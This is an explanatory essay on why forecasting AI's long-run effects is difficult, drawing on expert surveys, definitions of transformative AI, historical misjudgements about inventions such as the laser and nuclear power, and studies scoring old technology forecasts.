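# Why the long-run effects of AI on civilisation are hard to forecast while the technology is young

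## What is being forecast, and in what sense is AI still young?

Long-range forecasts of artificial intelligence estimate what AI systems will be able to do ten or more years from now, how widely people will use them, and how much society will change as a result. Governments, companies and research funders all act on some answer to these questions, but the people best placed to answer them disagree. Any technology is hard to forecast before its uses have settled, and AI presents its own difficulty because its abilities have grown quickly and very unevenly.

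In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dated from 1859. Informed people still disagree about whether AI will be as important as the credit card, electricity or agriculture. Six months before the proof, a panel of experts gave on average a 35% chance that AI would match electricity in importance by 2040, a 24% chance that it would match agriculture and an 11% chance that it would match the rise of humans, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That leaves about a 30% chance that AI would be no more important than the credit card.

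### Capability, deployment and transformation

A forecast about AI may concern capability (what a system can do), deployment (how widely people use it) or transformation (how far society changes as a result). Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, trace much apparent disagreement to people mixing these up. In their example, a researcher predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do) by 2030, an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and both may be right.

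Driverless taxis show that a forecast can be right about what AI can do and wrong about how widely it is used. In April 2025 Waymo reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week in the United States, in cars that need no human intervention within the areas and conditions they are built for. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares that figure with an estimated 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day and puts the share at about 0.27%. Someone who predicted in 2015 that driverless cars would carry paying passengers within ten years would have been right, but if they had also predicted that most passengers would ride that way by then, they would have been wrong about deployment and about any effects on taxi drivers they inferred from it.

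Forecasts of capability can also be too cautious. In 2025 the median expert on the panel run by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these seven mathematical problems, was solved the following year. A forecaster surprised by that result may still have been right about how slowly hospitals or law firms would adopt AI.

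A 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss shows how much the choice of target matters. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of the 69-year gap reflects a judgement about deployment, and part comes from the wording of the questions, which strongly affects answers in such surveys.

Researchers set different thresholds even for capability alone. Sarma and colleagues count an ability as existing once any system has it, and the first such system is probably still inside the company that built it. The scenarios in Murphy and colleagues require a system to do the task about as reliably as a professional, for no more than that professional's salary. For its 2026 question about AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute allowed running costs of up to five times those of human labour. A system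 that performs very well but costs more than that would meet only Sarma and colleagues' threshold.

The time between the stages is uncertain too. Electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Software travels over existing networks, and a sufficiently able system might help people put it to use. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that the old lag will hold, though they do not offer a new estimate.

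### An old field and an immature technology

A technology is immature while its performance, main uses and necessary complements are still changing fast. A complement is another invention, skill, institution or resource without which the technology has little effect, as cars have little effect without roads. Age is a poor guide to maturity. The jet airliner entered service in 1952, only four years before the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a research field. Yet airliners now cruise at about the speed they reached in the 1960s, and their main use is settled.

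The general-purpose systems that most people now mean by "AI" are far younger than the field. Writing in late 2025, Shiller (2026) says in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that modern forms of AI have existed for roughly a decade and that the public has been aware of them for less than five years. He is fairly comfortable projecting current trends to 2030 but finds later years increasingly murky, because 2035 depends on what happens in 2030, and 2040 on what happens in 2035.

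AI performance is improving so fast that forecasts can go out of date while researchers are still collecting them. The testing organisation METR tracks the length of software tasks that a model can complete with 80% success, measured by the hours a human expert would need. The best figure was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the figure for the end of the year. The typical answer was between three and four hours. METR published a result of three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

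The uses of AI are also unsettled. Experts in Murphy and colleagues disagreed widely about what share of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. The top quarter said more than half, and the bottom quarter said less than a tenth. The list of what the systems cannot do is not fixed either. The same panel named invented facts, shallow reasoning outside mathematics and programming, and the lack of lasting memory between sessions among the main limits of 2025, and the organisers then had to ask which of these would still be serious in 2030. As for complements, AI used about 1% of American electricity in 2024 and the median expert expected 7% by 2030, which would require a good deal of new generating capacity.

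By the end of 2026 the strongest models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, work as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, alone or in large teams. They often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still excel in some fields and struggle in others, a pattern often called jaggedness. More than a billion people use AI of some kind, but its effects on the whole economy are harder to see. A late-2025 review of labour-market research by Murphy and colleagues found that overall effects on employment remained small, with some evidence of a significant fall in entry-level hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI.

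### Grading significance

Economists call an invention a general-purpose technology if people use it across most of the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) puts AI in this class and ties its gains to complements such as data, computing power and the redesign of organisations. Forecasters can infer from this classification what kind of effect to expect, but not how large it will be, because the class includes both steam power and electricity, whose effects differed in size.

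The term "transformative AI" is meant to specify how large a change is being forecast. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition in the *ETAI White Paper* (2024), on the economics of the subject, also requires the transition to take much less time than those revolutions did. These definitions require a larger change than the word "transformative" suggests. Karnofsky's colleague Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

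Other writers also use "transformative" for smaller changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three levels. "Narrowly transformative" AI changes one sector, such as warfare or education, in a practically irreversible way. "Transformative" AI does so across most important aspects of life. "Radically transformative" AI changes the measures of human progress themselves, or reverses trends thought to be permanent. On this scheme, electricity and the combustion engine were transformative, and the steam engine and farming were radically transformative. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which adopts the scheme for a strategy game, suggests that generative AI at the time might already have been entering the middle level. Two people can therefore agree on the facts while one says transformative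 AI has arrived and the other says it is decades away. The term is most useful in Karnofsky's strong sense of AI whose effect on society is at least comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* collects several attempts to define AI's long-run effects on civilisation in measurable terms. Its examples include AI doing most of the world's full-time jobs, AI earning more than half of total world wages, and an irreversible shift in power or security. These events are very different, and some could happen without the others.

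The statistician Nate Silver proposed a graded scale in his book *On the Edge* (2024). His Technological Richter Scale borrows from the scale for earthquakes, with each level standing for a much larger and rarer disturbance than the one below. Levels 1 to 4 run from a passing idea in the shower to an invention that somebody pays for. The upper levels are these:

| Level | Rank | Examples |
|---|---|---|
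| 5 | Important within its product category | A leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | Post-it notes, the video recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, the motor car, the internet |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the printing press |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans to dominance |

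Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* lists three conditions that must all be met to put AI at the top: AI that can do nearly anything people can, including work that calls for taste and judgement; robots that come close to the same standard in physical tasks; and advances in materials and manufacturing. Silver's own example is AI replacing humans in the dominant position on Earth.

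The scale is useful in conversation but imprecise as a measure. A logarithmic scale needs a defined quantity and a fixed multiple for each step, and nobody has specified either for technologies. Silver says that a magnitude 7 earthquake is ten times as powerful as a magnitude 6, which is true of the shaking a seismograph records, but the energy released is about thirty-two times greater. The choice of multiple matters a great deal. If each level means ten times the impact of the one below, and someone gives a 90% chance to level 8 and 10% to level 10, the average level is 8.2, which suggests an impact slightly greater than electricity's. But the expected impact is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 times that of a level 8 technology, and over nine-tenths of it comes from the 10% chance of level 10.

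Placing technologies on the scale is also a matter of taste. In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Silver ranks the blockchain above the microwave oven, and thinks that credit cards might deserve an 8. It is unclear whether a score measures what a technology has done or what it could do. Silver gives nuclear weapons a 9 largely for their potential to destroy humanity. Mowshowitz, writing when models were much weaker than they are now, held that AI was already assured of an 8 even though its effects had not yet reached a 7. The scale measures only how large the effects are, so a 10 covers both the best and the worst futures that people imagine for AI.

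### Terms for judging a forecast

Murphy and colleagues told their panel that they would never resolve the question about Silver's scale, because the answer is "inherently subjective". Nobody will be able to score those forecasts, and scoring is the usual way to find out whether a forecaster deserves trust. Much of scoring concerns calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) points out that a record of being right half the time can't be judged without stated probabilities, because it is poor for someone who was 90% confident but expected for someone who was 50% confident. Good calibration can also take little skill, since anyone can achieve it by giving even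 odds on tosses of a fair coin.

Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. Most earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Most of the forecasts in Philip Tetlock's project for that tournament looked one to six months ahead. Muehlhauser counts a forecast as long-range if it looks at least ten years ahead, though Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, call definitions of the term "conveniently elastic". One long-range forecast, made in 1972, was that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

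Forecasters often begin from a reference class, the set of past cases that supplies a starting estimate. To estimate the chance that a country will acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years, they might look at how often comparable countries did so over similar periods. People disagree about which reference class to use for AI. Starting from steam and electricity surely gives a higher estimate than starting from all the inventions that enthusiasts once likened to them.

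A 1964 forecast was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that outperformed people at chess would have counted. Such a machine has domain-limited superhuman ability, meaning it outperforms the best humans in some fields but not all. The models of 2026 can do far more than a chess program, but they still fit that description.

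How much difference such ability makes depends partly on bottlenecks. A bottleneck is the slowest or scarcest part of a process, and it limits the gain from speeding up the rest. According to figures that Murphy and colleagues gave their panel, new drugs have taken 10.5 years on average to get from the first human trials to approval. A system that designs a molecule in an afternoon does not by itself shorten any of those trials. "Returns to intelligence" means how much more people can achieve by adding intelligence while other resources stay fixed. In drug development, these returns depend heavily on whether better-designed molecules fail less often in trials.

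## Why is the importance of an invention so hard to see at the start?

People often misjudge how important an invention will be even after they know that it works. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the Stanford economist Nathan Rosenberg thought this was because they still have to find out what it is good for and what else it needs. Earlier research had concentrated on whether a device would work at all, because most attempts at innovation fail. Rosenberg also disagreed with Joseph Schumpeter, whose influential theory of innovation held that the big uncertainties were over once an entrepreneur had brought an invention to market, and that everyone else only had to imitate it.

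### Rosenberg's argument

Inventions usually arrive in a primitive form. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was more than 100 feet long and relied on 18,000 vacuum tubes all working at once. Before 1950, the prevailing view was that a few computers would probably satisfy the whole world's demand, and Rosenberg thinks this was not necessarily far wrong for machines like ENIAC. But people overlooked how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become. Most research is meant to produce improvements of this kind. In surveys of American companies, about 80% of research and development spending went on products that already existed.

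Experts can misjudge how much a technology will improve even when its use is obvious. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences considered whether a gas turbine, the basis of the jet engine, could power aircraft. It concluded that this was impractical because a turbine would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, while existing piston engines weighed slightly over one. Within a year British engineers were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

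With other inventions, people cannot tell at first which properties will be useful. The laser, which makes a beam of light by exciting atoms, was not an obvious substitute for anything people already used, so they could not estimate demand from an existing market. Over the next thirty years, people used lasers to take precise measurements, repair detached retinas, cut cloth, play compact discs and print documents. Similarly, doctors had used aspirin for nearly a century before researchers established that it reduces heart attacks, and beta blockers, introduced for two heart conditions, now treat more than twenty.

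The laser's largest effect depended on another technology, optical fibre. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the laser, recalled that the patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent it. Light waves had never been important in communications, so the lawyers thought the invention had little to do with the company's business. To see its value, they would have had to know about optical fibre, which existed in the early 1960s but could not yet carry telephone calls. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once. The first fibre-optic one, laid in 1988, carried 40,000, and those of the early 1990s carried nearly 1.5 million. As late as 1981, a book on the telecommunications industry that Rosenberg calls excellent did not discuss fibre at all.

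Inventions can also create demand for the complements they lack. In a later essay, *Radical Innovations* (BBVA OpenMind), Rosenberg describes how the laser turned optics from a neglected field into a busy one, because advances in optics could now be very profitable. Some effects of an invention appear much sooner than others. Cheap electricity gave rise to an electrochemical industry almost at once, but the productivity gains in factories took decades.

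People tend to picture a new technology as an addition to the system they already have. In the 1830s and 1840s they thought of railways as feeders for the canals, useful where the terrain ruled out a canal. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy", and the telegraph company Western Union declined to buy it for $100,000. Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor of radio, expected people to use it where wires could not reach. He thought his customers would be steamship companies, newspapers and navies sending private messages from one point to another. When someone first proposed broadcasting to the public, a future leader of the industry could think of no regular use for it except Sunday sermons.

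Many important inventions began as solutions to a narrow problem. British inventors built the steam engine in the eighteenth century to pump water out of flooded mines, and for a long time people regarded it only as a pump. After a series of improvements it powered textile mills and ironworks, then railways and ships, and later electric generators. Rosenberg suggests that a major innovation is one that prompts further innovation and investment across a wide area. If so, people cannot tell how important a machine will be by studying it alone, because most of its importance comes from things others have yet to invent.

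Finally, someone has to identify a need that the invention can meet. Marconi understood how radio worked, but David Sarnoff, a Russian immigrant with little education, imagined it bringing news and music into every home, and his company RCA made that happen after the First World War. In 1956, Howard Aiken, a computing pioneer at Harvard, still thought of the computer as a device for solving scientific problems. He said it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered" if a machine designed for differential equations turned out to suit a department store's billing.

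### Uncertainty and ignorance

Rosenberg says that people facing an early laser or computer were in "ignorance" rather than "uncertainty". People who are uncertain can still give informative probabilities for the possible outcomes. The 1940 committee could have done this, because its members knew that pounds per horsepower was the number that mattered and could have stated a range for it. The lawyers at Bell Labs could not have given useful odds on lasers carrying telephone calls through glass, because they had not thought of the possibility.

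Forecasters who list the right possibilities also need to know how much each depends on the others. Suppose there is an even chance that lasers will become good enough for telephone use, and an even chance that optical fibre will. If the two are independent, the chance of getting both is 25%. If progress in one attracts so much money to the other that they succeed or fail together, the chance is 50%. Rosenberg says we know very little about such connections even in hindsight, and he doubts that a "rational" decision is possible without that knowledge.

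This may go too far, because a forecaster who cannot name an invention's future uses can still estimate the chance that it will have an important one nobody has thought of. The estimate would be based on how many of the inventions that once looked similar turned out to have such a use. Rosenberg doesn't count the ones that never did, so we can't tell from his cases whether the estimate would be informative.

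### Knowledge spread among strangers

In *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, Bresnahan (2012) argues that the later uses of an invention are hard to foresee partly because the necessary knowledge is spread among people who do not know one another's needs. Engineers know what they can build, while people at a bank or a shop know which of their tasks are slow and expensive. He calls what people in one firm or industry know about another "entrepreneurial knowledge" and argues that it is often scarce.

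A small model shows how this can stop a valuable invention from being made. Someone is considering whether to develop invention A, which might later be combined with invention B from another industry. The expected profit is

V(A) − r + λ × k × V(A,B)

where V(A) is what A earns by itself, r is the cost of developing it, V(A,B) is the extra value of combining it with B, λ is the share of that extra value that goes to A's inventor, and k is the probability, in the inventor's judgement, of finding a B that fits. Say that A costs $10 million to develop and earns $8 million alone, that the combination is worth another $100 million, and that the inventor would receive 30% of this. With k at 5%, the expected result is a loss of half a million dollars, and A stays on the drawing board. If B is already on sale, the inventor can examine it. Should that raise k to 50%, the expected result becomes a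 profit of $13 million.

Companies whose products depend on each other can normally sign a contract or merge. Jones (2012), in *Comment on "Generality, Recombination, and Reuse"*, points out that this does not help early on, because the inventor does not know whom to merge with. Bresnahan adds that even if the right people met, they might not understand each other, since they would be discussing two things that did not yet exist.

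People often get past this difficulty by starting with a less valuable use that somebody understands well. Scientists and engineers built the first computers because they needed calculations, for artillery tables and later for the hydrogen bomb, and they knew how to build a calculating machine. IBM already sold data-processing equipment to businesses in the 1930s, but it invested mainly in mechanical and electromechanical devices. Once the scientists' computers existed and their design was public, companies that knew about office work could see how to use them. IBM recognised the computer's potential as a business machine from about 1951, five years before Aiken's remark about department stores, so not everyone shared his failure of foresight.

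The main uses of the personal computer were also hard to foresee. In 1978 Apple suggested that customers could use the Apple II for games, teaching and household budgets, and in future to control burglar alarms and switch the lights on and off while they were away. The spreadsheet and the word processor made the personal computer a standard office tool, and both came from outsiders whom the founders of the industry had never met.

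In some cases many people had the right general idea and still could not make it work. By 1983 American bankers expected customers to manage their money through home information services, and banks, publishers and technology companies spent heavily on building them for the next dozen years. Bresnahan thinks they failed because none of them knew enough about all the other services customers wanted. The open internet succeeded partly because nobody needed that knowledge. A courier company such as FedEx could put parcel tracking online without negotiating with anyone. In a 2010 draft of the same work, *Generality, Recombination and Re-Use*, Bresnahan remarks that almost all important ideas "have been anticipated somewhere". It is therefore easy to find someone who was right after the event, but an investor or a government could not necessarily have identified that person beforehand.

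A technology's makers are not necessarily the best people to ask about its effects, because much of what they would need to know emerges only as people in other trades try it out. By then it is harder to change course, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

### Selection bias

Rosenberg chose to study only technologies that had large economic effects, and he described his evidence as "anecdotal". That choice largely determined which mistakes he could find, because a study of inventions that all became very important will turn up people who expected too little of them and hardly anyone who expected too much.

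A list of only the successful inventions can make even excellent forecasters look foolish. If contemporaries gave each of a thousand inventions a 2% chance of becoming important, and twenty did, their forecasts were perfectly calibrated. But a historian who studies only those twenty will find that people thought each one had a 98% chance of not becoming important.

Luc Soete, an economist whose comments appear with Rosenberg's paper, suspected that historians may also be drawn to the technologies with the most surprising effects and pass over important ones that developed much as people expected. He wanted to see a more complete list of major technologies before accepting the argument. The quotations may be selected too. In the early years, as Bresnahan notes, many people predicted computers would be useful for everything, but people now repeat the dismissive forecasts.

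In another published comment, the economic historian Joel Mokyr disputes the idea that people lacked imagination. Writers of the 1950s imagined a great deal, including routine space travel and governments with total control over their citizens, but decentralised information and communication arrived instead. On this view, people expected too much of some developments and too little of others, and a fair test of foresight has to include both errors.

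### Technologies that people overestimated

Forecasts for nuclear power are among the best documented. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Forecasts twenty years later were more careful and included detailed calculations. Goodman and Krymm, in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), estimated that the world would have about 3,600 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity by 2000, with a maximum of 5,300. According to the IAEA, the world's 438 reactors had a total capacity of 351 GW at the end of 2000, about a tenth of the central estimate. Even the lowest figure the Atomic Energy Commission published in 1974 was seven times too high. Nuclear power was still important, supplying some 16% of the world's electricity.

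The forecast seemed reasonable in 1975. The world had gone from two small power reactors in 1955 to about 200, with a total capacity of 92 GW. Oil prices had just quadrupled, and nuclear fuel was expected to cost no more than a quarter as much as oil for each unit of electricity. Goodman and Krymm named the main obstacles, including finance, construction delays, safety rules and public acceptance. They warned that earlier forecasts had depended on the forecaster's optimism and the date of the forecast. Estimates of American nuclear capacity in 1980 had risen from 40 GW in 1962 to 150 GW in 1970, then fallen to 102 GW by 1974.

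Forecasters of nuclear power did not foresee how much energy demand would change. Expensive oil had made reactors look attractive, but it also led people to use energy more efficiently. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences reports that well-known American energy models from the early 1970s all greatly overestimated the country's energy use in 2000. It adds that many forecasts are made to promote a political or social aim, such as building more power stations. By 1980 the IAEA had lowered its estimate of nuclear capacity in 2000 to between 1,030 and 1,650 GW, still about three to five times too high.

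Supersonic passenger flight fell much further short of its forecasts. Forecasts presented to an airline industry conference in 1967 put the market at 1,250 supersonic airliners between 1972 and 1978, according to the aviation news service FlightGlobal. The British Aircraft Corporation, which was developing Concorde with a French partner, expected to sell "at least 250". Only fourteen Concordes entered airline service. Past experience had supported the forecasts, because faster transport had always sold well until then.

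Rosenberg's own paper helps explain such cases, although he gives them little space. He calls Concorde a spectacular success as an aircraft and a financial disaster. A new technology has to succeed economically as well as technically. He also describes how older technologies improve when they face competition. Some of the greatest advances in wooden sailing ships came between 1850 and 1880, just after the iron steamships that eventually replaced them arrived. These advances cut the crew a ship needed by two-thirds. Concorde had to compete with large subsonic jets that were also new, and cheap to run.

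### Could contemporaries have told the difference?

*Advice and Dissent*, a book about scientists and American politics, recounts that the Stanford Research Institute supplied market estimates for President Kennedy's proposal to fund an American supersonic airliner, although the institute had concluded that there was "no economic justification" for the programme. Even the manufacturers bidding for the contract could make only a marginal case that the aircraft would compete with large subsonic jets. The government went ahead because the aircraft industry, the aviation agencies and the air force were convinced that supersonic transport was the next inevitable advance.

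A sceptical report from qualified experts is not enough to go on, however, because the turbine committee of 1940 also produced one and was badly wrong. The committee had to judge how far an immature engine could improve. The institute could largely assume that the aircraft would fly as planned, and had to judge whether enough passengers would pay to fly on it. Its task was easier because everyone already knew what a faster airliner was for. Nobody could have made the same calculation for the laser in 1960, when its uses were still unclear.

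This suggests that contemporaries are more likely to spot an overestimate when a technology has one known use and its performance is mostly settled. Nuclear power shows the limits of this rule. Its use was equally clear, but the cost calculations of 1975 favoured it, so a sceptic would have had to give more weight to obstacles that nobody could quantify. These cases are all famous, so they too are a biased sample. A proper test would take forecasts recorded in advance for many technologies, including forgotten ones, and score them all.

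### How far the argument applies to AI

AI is still improving quickly, but its forecasters are less likely to repeat the mistake people made about ENIAC, because few assume that AI will stay as it is. They routinely ask what systems will do in 2030 or 2040. They are more likely to repeat the nuclear forecasters' mistake of expecting rapid early growth to continue. The seriousness of that risk depends on the kind of progress involved. Soete observed that chip designers could follow a fairly straightforward engineering path, while drug research depended much more on trial and error. If AI improves the way chips did, its capability may be easier to predict than its uses.

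People often describe a new technology in terms of an older system. Some of the thresholds discussed earlier do this by comparing an AI system's work and cost with a professional's. The comparison is practical, but it treats AI as a substitute for workers in existing jobs. Railways would also have scored well as a cheaper kind of canal, but the score would not have reflected most of what they later did.

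AI differs more clearly from the steam engine in how it has spread. For a long time people saw the steam engine only as a pump, whereas today's AI models are sold as general tools and are already very widely used. In Bresnahan's terms, people in almost every trade can now examine the invention and look for a use in their own work. That should shorten the search for applications, but the forecast that AI will be useful everywhere is no more specific than the same forecast was for computers.

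Complements, the other technologies and changes an invention depends on, remain a serious source of uncertainty. Modern AI depends on graphics chips that nobody planned for it. *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018) traces these chips, now used for parallel computing, back to the demands of video games. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024), Bresnahan finds that the early commercial uses of AI were very profitable but narrow, and appeared where companies did not first have to reorganise their work around digital systems. He argues that AI will need further innovations before it becomes a general-purpose technology across business, and that all the routes to this require such reorganisation.

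AI may be able to help invent the technologies it lacks, whereas a laser could create demand for better fibre but could not help design it. Economists call techniques that make inventing easier "methods of invention". The classic example is a way of breeding hybrid corn. That method worked only for corn, as *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) points out, while researchers in many fields have adopted deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, find suggestive evidence that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention. If they are right, AI's effects may take less time to appear than those of earlier technologies did.

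How much AI shortens the delays will depend on which complements are missing. AI can already write software and propose designs for materials and machines. It can do less when the missing complement is other people's consent. Mokyr criticises Rosenberg for leaving out resistance to new technology from competitors, regulators and people who disapprove of it. Barthélemy Thimonnier invented a sewing machine, and John Kay invented the flying shuttle, a device that sped up weaving. Both machines worked, but angry neighbours burned down each inventor's workshop and forced him to flee.

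## How accurate have long-range forecasts of technology and world affairs been?

Several researchers have collected and scored large numbers of old forecasts, because famous successes and failures don't show how often forecasters are right. In 2019 Muehlhauser reviewed these studies for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how much it could rely on its own long-range forecasts when making grants. He concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from the studies.

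He gave seven reasons. Forecasters often wrote too vaguely for anyone to tell later whether they were right. When forecasts were precise, the figures needed to check them might be missing or in conflict. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities. Nobody had recorded what a simple method, such as extending a straight line, would have predicted for the same questions, so a high score might only mean the questions were easy. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because usually nobody planned to check their forecasts. The studies were not controlled experiments, so they could not show which methods caused better results. And it was unclear whether the old forecasts resembled the ones Open Philanthropy needed.

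Two of his examples show how much the wording matters. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 can be checked against the official figure. A 1964 forecast that a "central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991 is harder to judge. Computer networks grew steadily from the late 1960s, so it came true in one decade if "wide" means thousands of people, in a later one if it means millions, and later still if it means billions. Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to check. To test a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, someone has to decide where each city ends.

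As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known forecasting exercises ever checked the forecasts. Outsiders did so decades later and had to make up their own rules for what counted as right.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "a good prediction" that had come true, and about 45% met that standard.

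The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. They gave some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright suggested that this was because computing and communications equipment had been getting better and cheaper for years by 1967, so forecasters had a steady trend to follow.

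Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list, which might mean only that they thought most of the innovations had a good chance. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If the innovations on the second list were less likely than those on the first, Kahn and Wiener must have put everything on the first list above 83%.

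It is harder to say whether 45% was a poor result, because nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same hundred innovations. We therefore don't know how many of the correct forecasts were obvious at the time. Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, although their book contains hundreds of statements that read like predictions.

### Why the scores run from 14% to 76%

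Later studies used larger samples and stricter rules. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) looked at nine features of technology forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Experts were best at predicting which events would happen, and numerical methods gave the most accurate dates.

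A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so an event predicted ten years ahead could come up to three years early or late. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with only 14% of longer ones.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up that Open Philanthropy commissioned, estimated how often random guesses would be right. Carie Mullins, who had worked on the 2013 study, imagined a guesser who picks a date between 1 and 36 years ahead for an event that will happen within a 59-year period. The average guess is about 18 years ahead and counts as correct if the event falls within a window of 11 or 12 years, roughly a fifth of the period. Mullins put the success rate at 21%. By that standard, the long-range forecasts in the 2013 study did worse than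 random guessing.

Muehlhauser rejects the models of random guessing in both studies. His main objection to the later one is that it treats every forecast as a guess at a date, when many are not. For example, one forecaster said that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, which describes the state of affairs in that year, not when an event would happen. The claim that long-range forecasts are worse than guessing also depends on the assumption of 59 years, which nobody can check. If the event could fall anywhere in the next hundred years, the same calculation would give the guesser a success rate of 11 or 12%, and the forecasters' 14% would be slightly better than chance.

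The follow-up covered economics, population, energy and the environment as well as technology. Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, all looking at least ten years ahead, and could check 435 of them. About 35% of those succeeded, and the rate hardly differed between forecasts of ten years and those of more than twenty. This may be partly because the allowed error grows with the length of the forecast. A thirty-year forecast could be nine years off and still count as a success.

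Some forecasts were scored oddly. One from 1975 correctly described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. It was marked as a failure because the stations already had those antennas in 1972, 13 years before the predicted date.

Mullins also reported that every forecasting method was more accurate than random guessing, but the figures don't support this. Forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 21% for random guesses. The statistical test could only detect whether a method was clearly worse than guessing, and when it didn't, Mullins took that as evidence that the method was better. Forecasts based on numerical trends did much better, at 48%. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single RAND report of 1964, so their low score may reflect that report more than experts in general.

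Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found much higher accuracy. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including one novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to rate how far each had come true. The average rating was 0.76 on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true).

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from how the two studies defined success. Fye and colleagues required an event to happen near its predicted date. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, as a fully tested system, a product on sale or equipment in experimental use, so a weapon that arrived ten years early still counted as a success. They ignored deployment because armies often wait for a war before they buy new weapons, and they wanted to judge the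 technology separately from the politics.

The scoring method helped the forecasters by leaving out statements that were too vague to judge and by not counting important technologies they had missed. But it hurt them by turning cautious statements about what might be possible into flat predictions. For example, a statement that a weapon would be available if research went well was scored as a prediction that it would be available.

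Forecasts about sensing, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright had found a similar difference in the forecasts from 1967, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. The greater accuracy of forecasts about information technology is the most consistent finding in these studies, although the military forecasts came from the same decades of rapid progress in computing that helped Kahn and Wiener's forecasts.

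### World affairs over 25 years

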